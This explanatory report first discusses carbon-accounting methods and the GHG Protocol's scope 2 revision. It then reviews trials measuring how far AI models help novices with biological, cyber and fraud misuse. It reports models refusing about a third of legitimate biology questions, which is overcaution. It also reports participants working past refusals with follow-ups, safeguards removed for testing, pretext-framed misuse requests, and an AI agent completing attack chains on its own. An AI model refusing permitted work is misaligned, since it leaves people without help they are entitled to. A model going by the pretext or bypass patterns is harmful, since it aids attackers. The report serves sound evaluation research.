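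Over time, a project also affects which power stations companies build or close. Analysts call the effect on existing stations the operating margin and the effect on construction and closure the build margin. Suppose the operating margin is 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the build margin is only 0.1, because most new stations would have been clean anyway. Then 100 megawatt-hours of new wind power prevents 40 tonnes using the operating margin, 10 using the build margin, and 25 if the two are weighted equally. Nobody can observe the right weights directly, which is the difficulty Ekvall described for the Nordic grid.

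The analyst first has to establish additionality, meaning that the project would not have gone ahead anyway. The old dam fails this test. The GHG Protocol asked which additionality tests should be compulsory. According to its *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), 64% of respondents chose a regulatory test, which excludes projects that the law already requires. About half chose a timing test, which checks whether the buyer committed before the decision to invest. Only 17% wanted to require a financial analysis, although that comes closest to showing whether the project needed the money.

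The consultation also proposed a formula that multiplies electricity by marginal emission rates. Of the 133 respondents who gave a view, 84 (63%) considered it inappropriate. Many objected to the amount of hourly data it needs. Others called it one-sided because it counts the emissions that a company's projects avoid but not those that its consumption causes. For example, if the marginal rate is 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a company that opens a factory using 1,000 megawatt-hours and sponsors a wind farm producing 100 could report the 40 tonnes avoided and omit the 400 tonnes the factory added. The technical subgroup that drafted the formula originally proposed counting both.

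### The revision of the electricity rules

The GHG Protocol consulted on its main scope 2 proposals between October 2025 and January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses. Large organisations would have to match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and all certificates would have to come from generators that could plausibly deliver power to the buyer. According to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of respondents strongly favoured hourly matching, but only 12% of businesses did. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power and be burdensome to administer and audit. Supporters of the stricter rules replied in an open letter, which the environmental group CATF (2026) published in June. They agreed that the rules would make zero scope 2 emissions harder to reach, and considered this a strength.

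Neither condition would exclude the old dam, which runs at all hours on the company's own grid. Stricter matching could still lead to new projects indirectly. If many companies need clean power for every hour of the night in their own region, existing supplies may well run short, making certificates expensive and new projects worth building. This depends on how much clean power is still unclaimed. Some respondents therefore wanted to limit claims to newer projects, a condition the consultation draft did not contain.

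The GHG Protocol's staff sorted the disagreement into two "theories of change". According to the first, requiring companies to match their electricity use with power from new plants, generated in the same hour and place, directs money to new capacity where companies use power. According to the second, annual matching with wide or no geographic limits keeps the market large and so raises more money overall. Both are predictions about consequences, but the disagreement is about how to calculate an attributional figure. A rule could lead to new wind farms even if the figure it produces doesn't measure any company's contribution to them.

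As of late 2026, the matter remains open. In an informal poll at the July meeting of the GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a supermajority backed developing two market-based figures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board has not decided whether companies must report both. The technical working group was due to reconvene in September. Meanwhile, the GHG Protocol (2026) is merging its corporate standards with that of the International Organization for Standardization. According to its list of questions and answers (GHG Protocol, 2026), a joint consultation is planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028.

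The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets rules for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reports. But its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

A separate group, Actions and Market Instruments, is continuing the work on consequential methods. It plans for companies to publish three statements, one for physical emissions, one for market-based emissions and one for the impact of their actions. The GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start early to report the three separately and not subtract one from another. Separate reporting addresses the unintended consequence that respondents to the consultation raised most often, that people would confuse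 avoided emissions with cuts in a company's own inventory and count the same tonnes twice.

### Four suppliers and a limit

Consequential figures measure what a company changes, but a regulator that dropped inventories and used only those figures would run into problems. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burrit and Christ, 2019) explains these problems using a market with four suppliers that come into production in a fixed order as demand grows.

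| Supplier | Units produced | Emissions per unit (kg) | Emissions (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 45 | 7 on average | 315 |

Suppliers A, B and C are already producing all they can. If a customer buys one more unit from A because it is cleanest, another customer has to buy from a different supplier. Only D can expand, so the extra unit adds 10 kg whichever supplier the customer chooses. The same figure applies to every buyer who asks what one unit more or less would change. Multiplying that figure by all 45 units gives 450 kg, but the market emits only 315 kg. An attributional account that assigns every unit the average of 7 kg adds up to 315 kg.

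Adding up marginal figures can overstate or understate a market's emissions. Suppose a government limits this market to 360 kg. A regulator who adds up the marginal figures would conclude that the market is 90 kg over the limit, when it is 45 kg under. Now suppose D is a clean supplier that emits 2 kg per unit, and the limit is 200 kg. The marginal figures add up to 90 kg, but actual emissions are 235 kg, so the regulator would approve a market that is over its limit.

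The figure of 10 kg is still correct for the last few units, but it is a mistake to apply it to all 45. If customers buy ten fewer units in the original market, emissions fall by 100 kg, while the average would give 70. Brander and colleagues accept that an analyst can add consequential results by taking decisions in sequence, each starting where the previous one ended. If buyers left this market one after another, D would close first, then C, B and A, and the savings of 100, 90, 75 and 50 kg would sum to 315. But each buyer's figure would then depend on when that buyer left. Choosing an order therefore amounts to choosing a rule for dividing a total, which brings back attributional accounting.

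Credits for displaced production also prevent consequential figures from adding up to the amount of carbon dioxide that reached the atmosphere. The Swedish plant emitted 30 tonnes, but the consequential figure for its heat was minus 6 tonnes when the plant displaced coal power. That figure is still a sensible answer to a question about expanding district heating.

Warming depends on that amount, and climate targets start from it. Brander and colleagues cite a budget of 550 to 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050 for keeping warming to 2°C. Some target-setting schemes divide such a budget among industries and then among companies, which works only if the companies' figures sum to actual emissions. A similar problem arises when each AI developer measures only the risk that its model adds to the risk from everyone else's models.

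### The trawler and the fish buyer

Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, presents the fight over these rules as one about who is responsible for each ton of carbon. Researchers in life cycle assessment had already argued over the same question. In 2018, Bo Weidema and colleagues wrote that responsibility, taken literally, concerns consequences that an actor can change. On their view, a consistent and socially responsible decision-maker must always answer for the consequences of its decisions, and may also take responsibility for other activities in its supply chain. They thought it inconsistent to answer for what suppliers do while ignoring the effects of one's own choices. On this view, a company should make whichever change brings the most improvement for the money, whether inside or outside its supply chain.

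Brander and colleagues reply that a company cannot determine what it is responsible for from consequences alone. Failing to act also has consequences, so a company responsible for all the consequences of its choices would have to account for every useful thing it could have done but didn't, including things it never considered. That list is practically endless, while a rule such as "all the impacts of the processes in our physical supply chain" gives a finite one.

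Brander and colleagues also argue that some responsibilities don't arise from any particular decision. Parents are continuously responsible for their children, and producers may be similarly responsible for their supply chains. In an example taken from Weidema, a food company buys wild fish from boats that drag nets along the seabed. If other buyers would have taken the fish, the purchase causes no extra damage, but Brander and colleagues still see an intuitive duty of care.

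The example also offers a stronger argument than intuition alone. Suppose five companies buy all the fish, and many others would replace any one that stopped. Each company can truthfully say that its effect is close to zero, yet the trawlers go on destroying the seabed. An account that lists only individual effects omits the damage the buyers cause together. Developers who say that a rival would supply the same AI capability anyway are in much the same position as these buyers.

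Weidema argued that responsibilities need not add up to the total harm. Responsibility is not conserved as mass is, so several actors can each take full responsibility for the same harm. Brander and colleagues agree, and point out that the GHG Protocol's scopes already work this way. A tonne of emissions from a gas-fired power station is scope 1 for the operator and scope 2 for the customer who buys the electricity. Adding up scope 1 alone still gives the total.

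That reply weakens the case for supply-chain responsibility. If scope 1 figures are enough to keep a total under a limit, additivity gives no reason for a company to take responsibility for its suppliers' emissions as well. The case then rests on the argument about roles and on the need for a manageable place to start.

The rebuttal, *Social responsibility is always consequential* (2019), maintains that the critique never directly challenges Weidema's central conclusion. The complaint is fair for the first half of that conclusion, that a responsible company must look at consequences, because Brander and colleagues themselves insist that only consequential methods are suitable for judging actions. The two sides differ over the word "may", which leaves supply-chain responsibility to the company's discretion. Brander and colleagues consider that responsibility necessary.

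### Using both accounts

Brander and colleagues propose "coupled accounting". A company first draws up an attributional inventory, which defines the impacts it is responsible for, and sets a target for reducing them. Before acting on the target, it does a separate consequential assessment of how each option would affect the wider system.

The fish buyer might aim to halve its trawling impacts within two years. Switching to farmed fish would cut the inventory figure to zero at little cost. The consequential assessment shows that other companies would buy the wild fish, so the damage would continue. The company therefore works with the trawler's owner to fit less harmful gear. By following the same procedure, the electricity buyer would choose the wind farm contract instead of treating the old dam's certificates as a reduction.

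The proposal deals better with actions that improve the inventory without reducing emissions than with actions that reduce emissions a great deal without improving the inventory. Suppose the electricity buyer could instead sponsor a wind farm of the same size on a distant grid, where it would displace coal power at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That would prevent 90 tonnes instead of 40, but under rules that require deliverable power the company would still report 32 tonnes of its own. The nearby wind farm is better for meeting the company's target, but the distant one is better under Weidema's principle. Coupled accounting has no rule for choosing between them when both pass the consequential check.

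Brander and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which Ekvall had raised with them. They suggest that companies could report a gross figure, the inventory, beside a net figure that adjusts it for reductions elsewhere. The company would then report 32 tonnes gross and minus 58 net. This rewards the better project, but the net figure is not additive, and additivity was the justification for the inventory. The home grid still emits 320 tonnes, but its customers' accounts total 230 when they include this company's net figure. Customers of the distant grid also report lower emissions because of the new wind farm, so part of the saving is counted twice. Following the GHG Protocol's advice against netting avoids both problems.

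The GHG Protocol's three statements are otherwise similar to coupled accounting, but a company can publish its impact statement long after signing the contract, whereas Brander and colleagues want the consequential assessment done before the decision. The GHG Protocol also doesn't specify which figure should count when the statements conflict. It has said that regulators and the organisations that run target-setting and disclosure programmes will decide.

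## Biology trials with novices: large gains on written tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory

Biological attacks are too rare for their number to show whether AI models make them more likely. Researchers therefore test whether a model helps people do the kind of work an attack would require. Two studies of mid-2025 models appear to conflict. In one, novices (people with little or no experience of laboratory biology) did much better with AI on written and computer-based tasks. In the other, novices working in a real laboratory completed a series of tasks no more often with AI than without it.

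### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, the largest of its kind made public. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to one with the internet alone. Staff told participants what to achieve, but they had to find a procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

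The five tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without AI.

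The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect roughly a quarter of the time.

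The trial is better evidence of how often novices with AI could complete the tasks than of how much the AI helped, which remains uncertain. A 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate has an upper limit of about 13%, so few novices could finish these tasks in eight weeks with the models of the time.

Several partial results favour AI. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They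 used this model only after low completion rates had weakened their planned analysis, so the estimate deserves less weight than a result from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

Possible reasons for the small gains appear in the logs and surveys. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

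### Up to 13 hours at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks done at a computer, from multiple-choice questions to problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

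Participants with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy with AI was roughly three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe these participants as 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

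Models working alone often scored even higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. The novices could have almost doubled their score by submitting a good model's answers unchanged. So the gain mostly reflects the models' own abilities, and it applies to misuse only where a written answer can complete the attacker's work.

On one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem, AI made no clear difference. The group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped less because they had given every participant the published paper describing the method. This explanation is uncertain, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models sometimes refused to help.

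### A pilot with ten people

An earlier laboratory study is too small to settle whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT and the internet finished, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without it. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

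Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt split at least this favourable to it about one time in four. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. The pilot was more useful for finding practical problems. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

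The three studies also differ in what the control group could use, whether the AI models' safeguards were on, and where the measured chain of steps ends.

| | Control group could use | Safeguards | Last step measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Search engines, videos, textbooks and databases; forums to read but not to post on; no email or messaging | Safety classifiers off | Separate tasks in a fully stocked laboratory |
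| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary internet search, with AI summaries turned off | Usual public safeguards on | An answer, a written design or computer code |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Any non-AI source online, plus brief expert help when stuck | No change reported | A bacterial sample containing the intended product |

### What could explain the gap

The choice of models explains little of the gap between the two larger studies, because both relied mainly on mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Safeguards can't explain it either, because any effect they had was to reduce the gains in the computer study, which still found larger gains.

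Part of the gap arises because the two studies report results on different scales. Converted to an odds ratio, the confidence interval for the main laboratory result runs from about 0.2 to 3.0, which just overlaps the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the computer tasks. The laboratory trial therefore makes a gain as large as the computer study's central estimate unlikely, but it doesn't exclude one near the bottom of that study's interval.

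The most obvious explanation for the lack of a clear gain in the laboratory is that the work requires physical skill. The popularity of YouTube supports this, since a video can show how to handle equipment. But the models also made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials before any handling began, so a lack of physical skill was not the only problem.

How each study measured success also matters. The computer study counted each correct answer separately, while the laboratory study counted participants as successful only if they completed all three core tasks. AI may have helped many people grow cells, but that could not raise the final figure unless the same people also completed the two harder tasks.

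Participants in the two studies may also have differed in their skill with AI. Some in the computer study had experience of testing models and writing prompts. In the laboratory trial everyone had four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, which counts against the idea that heavier use alone would have helped.

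Existing data can't separate these explanations, because the studies differ in all these ways at once. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. They want future studies to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. One way to do this would be to have the same people write a plan and then carry it out.

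Romero-Severson and colleagues propose dividing a procedure into segments and letting every participant attempt each segment, even after failing the previous one. That would have helped in the larger laboratory trial, where participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The trial therefore couldn't measure whether AI would have helped the participants who never reached virus production.

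No study covers the whole chain from intention to harm. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did not combine the tasks into one project. AI might help either less or more with those steps than with the tasks they tested. When Anthropic had experts probe its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, the experts rated it very strong at high-level work such as logistics, which a trial in a stocked laboratory cannot measure.

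### Planning trials and decisions about safeguards

AI developers run their own trials to decide which safeguards a model needs. In most of these trials, participants produce a written plan, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's early trials had only about 8 to 10 participants, but the results contributed to the company's 2025 decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

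The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes a larger trial. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The card reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, but the control group had just six people.

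Mythos Preview users made about a third fewer critical errors than Opus 4.6 users. That ratio is hard to translate into risk, because a protocol with four critical errors fails just as one with seven does. The reduction matters mainly if the user can find and correct the remaining errors. The ratio is also imprecise. Opus 4.6 users made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6, possibly because the Opus 4.6 users had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

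Anthropic judged the result against an absolute threshold, not by a ratio. It had set the threshold for notable capability at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the Mythos Preview group missed it by a wide margin. Because the threshold does not depend on the control group's results, a model could meet it even if the control group did equally well, or miss it despite a large improvement over that group.

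Anthropic's rules set two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, so it treats the model as if it does. The resulting safeguards include automatic filters, controls on who can get exemptions from them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher threshold, but still restricted access to some of its capabilities for biology research. No particular uplift figure determined the safeguards in either case.

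In one exercise reported in that card, two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, all PhD-level, were each paired with an AI specialist to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Because every team used the model, the exercise tested whether AI can make up for missing expertise, not how much it adds beyond internet access. In an outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged the company to expand its evaluations with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments.

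Amazon has used a more mechanical rule. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested 527 people with limited training in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) science. Some wrote attack plans with an unreleased model and others with a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. One group first planned without the model and then used it to improve the plan. To count as material, uplift had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, both for new plans and for improved ones.

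Only the radiological plans met that standard. The company then trained the model to resist the kinds of request involved, updated its content filters and repeated the test. This time the uplift did not cross the threshold. In biology, where 139 people took part, the company found no material uplift.

The 10% rule is hard to meet when success is unlikely. On a scale that measures the chance of success, it requires a rise of ten percentage points, so a model that quadrupled the chance from 2% to 8% would not meet it. By the lowest of the graders' averages, biology plans made with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. On that score, the plans could not have met the rule even if the control group had scored zero. The study could still have found uplift in other scores, such as the accuracy and completeness of the plans. But nobody carried out the plans, so all the scores are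 expert judgements.

### Safeguards on or off

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could contribute if someone stole it or bypassed its protections, which a company needs to know when deciding whether safeguards are necessary. If the safeguards are left on, the test shows what an ordinary user gains from the product as released.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found that two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions, while two models from other companies refused none. A trial of Claude without safeguards would therefore overstate how much help users of the public version get, unless they can get around the refusals.

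Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards barely hindered their participants, because 89.6% of those using AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, since some participants may have met a refusal without mentioning it, or may never have asked a question that triggered one. The finding also concerns mid-2025 models, and later models may have different safeguards.

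To measure the effect of the safeguards, a trial would need three groups: one without AI, one using the public version and one using the version without safeguards. None of these studies had all three. If 5% of people succeeded without AI, 8% with the public version and 15% with the unrestricted one, releasing the public version would add three percentage points to the success rate and the safeguards would prevent a further seven. A trial comparing only the unrestricted version with no AI would show a gain of ten points, and one comparing only the public version with no AI would show three.

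Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 built without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### Should the control group be able to ask for help?

In the large laboratory trial, people without AI could read online forums but could not post questions, send emails or message anyone. A common objection is that a real attacker would ask for help, perhaps under a false pretext. The control group might therefore do worse than a real attacker without AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

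The restrictions applied to both groups, so the comparison was fair. Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice who learns without outside assistance, and someone planning an attack might well avoid asking questions so as not to draw attention. But the objection is correct that the result applies only to such a person. Suppose 6% of novices succeed alone, 12% with either human advice or AI, and 13% with both. A trial that bans advice would find that AI adds six percentage points, and one that allows advice would find that it adds one. AI and advice could also reinforce each other, for instance if an adviser helps a novice spot a model's mistakes. A trial that bans advice would then understate AI's effect.

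One remedy is to let both groups use every realistic source of help, with AI as the only difference. This makes the trial more realistic but harder to control. Some participants will find better advisers than others, and people who answer questions on forums may use AI themselves, which would give the control group indirect help from AI.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues support the more modest recommendation that researchers state exactly which tools and ways of working AI is replacing. Otherwise, readers can easily mistake a gain over a search engine for a gain over everything an attacker could use. The interviews also support using standard sets of control conditions for common settings, so that results are easier to compare. Above all, the control group should match the decision the study is meant to inform. A government worried about isolated attackers needs a control group whose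 members work alone, but if its concern is organised groups, participants should be able to consult each other.

### Novices and experts

Another objection is that trials with novices study the wrong people. Some of the best-known biological attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had trained scientists among its members, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from new models before novices do. If so, trials with novices will detect the added risk late.

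The system cards partly support this view. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. But several experts independently told Anthropic that Mythos Preview helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that this could be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

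Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, and that specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. The largest gains would then fall in the middle of the range of expertise, but nobody has tested this directly. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI on cell culture work depended on prior experience in biology, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the trial could not measure the effect on people with real expertise.

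If AI doubled a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raised an expert's from 20% to 30%, the expert's chance would rise by far more percentage points. But novices greatly outnumber experts, so the effect on total harm depends on how many of each would try.

Experts are harder to study because their skills vary so much that small groups are unlikely to be evenly matched. Researchers can address this by having each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's two results. The ten people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues similarly alternated between working with and without AI, but in a fixed pattern. The method works less well if people learn something from AI on the first task that helps them on the second.

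### When both groups succeed

Suppose 80% of people can make something dangerous using only the internet, and 82% can do it with AI. The uplift is only two percentage points, but the absolute risk is very high. A company that reported only the uplift could make the risk seem low.

The small uplift is still the right figure for deciding whether to release the model, because withholding the model would prevent few successes. For the same reason, a government should look elsewhere for protection. Chan and colleagues describe the manufacture of synthetic DNA as a natural place for a safeguard, since a digital design must eventually become a physical molecule. Screening DNA orders could stop people whether or not they used AI. Reporting the success rates with and without AI, not just the difference between them, would help with both decisions.

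Similarly, in the chemical part of Amazon's study, plans made with the model passed an absolute benchmark for the likelihood of mass casualties, which Gupta and colleagues had based on historical attempts, but the model did not add material uplift. Their rule requires a model to pass every test, including the one for uplift, so this result did not count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic had a comparable problem with experts, who can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without a model. It therefore relied mainly on their ratings of how much Mythos Preview had helped, rather than on whether their plans looked feasible.

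A small difference can also mean that the task was too easy to show a larger one. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people without AI eventually finished, so the five with AI could have had at most two more successes. Success rates may also miss other benefits, such as speed. In the large laboratory trial, more than half of the control group managed cell culture, but the AI group managed it sooner.

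Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. If a task is too easy, they suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But a task can also be too hard. In the large trial, only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, and at a rate that low even a sizeable gain is hard to distinguish from chance. Adding obstacles also means that the absolute success rate no longer describes the original task.

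If researchers gave control groups older AI models, each new model might seem to add little while absolute capability kept rising. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

### Recommendations for later trials

An AI service can change during a trial. GPT-5 became available to the AI group about six weeks into the large laboratory trial, and Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer study. If every AI user gets a new model at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result applies to a changing service rather than a single model. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee researchers access to fixed model versions. One interviewee had seen the same model begin to refuse more requests after an update.

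Their interviewees also suggested measuring participants' skill with AI before the trial and balancing the groups on it. Researchers can then report results separately for more and less skilled participants.

Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing who had it, as Hong and colleagues did. To keep AI out of the control group, the interviewees proposed restricted computers, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the rules. The laboratory trial used restricted computers and a survey at the end. Four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

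Some of the recommendations require cooperation between organisations. A shared library of realistic tasks would spread the cost of developing them and make results easier to compare. Where full publication would be dangerous, researchers could give sensitive details only to approved readers. Interviewees also proposed asking experts and decision-makers, before a trial, what each possible result would imply, so that an unwelcome result would be harder to explain away.

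Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that trials of this kind should largely give up tests of statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to record in detail where participants get stuck and what AI does about it. These observations can suggest safeguards, such as having models refuse to explain how to operate particular equipment. But a developer deciding whether a model adds enough risk to justify restricting it also needs to estimate how large the effect is. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

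For now, the evidence does not support a numerical limit on biological risk. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive one with their formula for expected harm and concluded that the available data were too limited.

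## Cyberattacks and fraud: from one attacker's gain to total harm

Cyberattacks and fraud happen every day, so researchers can in principle study both how much AI helps an individual criminal and whether crime as a whole has grown. Most direct evidence still concerns individuals. To estimate the change in total harm from an individual's gain, researchers also need to know how many people attack, how often they try, how defenders react and how much each successful attack harms the victim.

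### Three attack chains and 157 participants

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of security challenges leading to a complete attack on a test system. The challenges involved network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

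Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. Splitting the 157 participants by skill and AI access leaves about 40 per group on average, so the 95% confidence interval around a difference in completion rates can extend about 20 points either way. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gain more.

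Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences could be due to chance. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

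A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, points the same way. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, with either code written by mid-2025 models or the internet alone. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis compared results task by task and estimated a 59% chance that someone with the code would do better than someone without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this result was not significant. Weaker participants closed about half the gap to the best ones when they had the code, though some of this may be luck, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next. Getting one step further causes no harm unless the attacker completes the remaining steps.

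The RAND results became dated within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. Using public models from April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

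No novices took part in this second test, so it doesn't measure uplift. But if novices can run the tool as easily as the researchers did, their gain on the harder chains would rise from roughly zero to nearly 100 percentage points. People with technical skills would gain almost as much, because they had also failed those chains. In both tests, the target was a vulnerable system that nobody was defending.

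### Scripted requests for help with fraud

UK AISI's own study of fraud used scripted requests rather than human participants. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) wrote sequences of requests that a criminal might make while planning a romance scam, impersonating a chief executive or stealing someone's identity. Each sequence had 12 requests, two for each of six stages, from planning through contact with the victim to evading detection and reaching more victims. Some versions stated a criminal purpose, while others asked for the same information under a pretext such as research for a security presentation. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios.

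The researchers ran 20,088 of these evaluations on 14 models. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded each response from one to six on two scales. Actionability measured whether the response contained material ready for use in a crime, and information access measured whether it went beyond what a person could find through a web search. On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored one or two, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. On information access, 67.5% of responses scored one or two.

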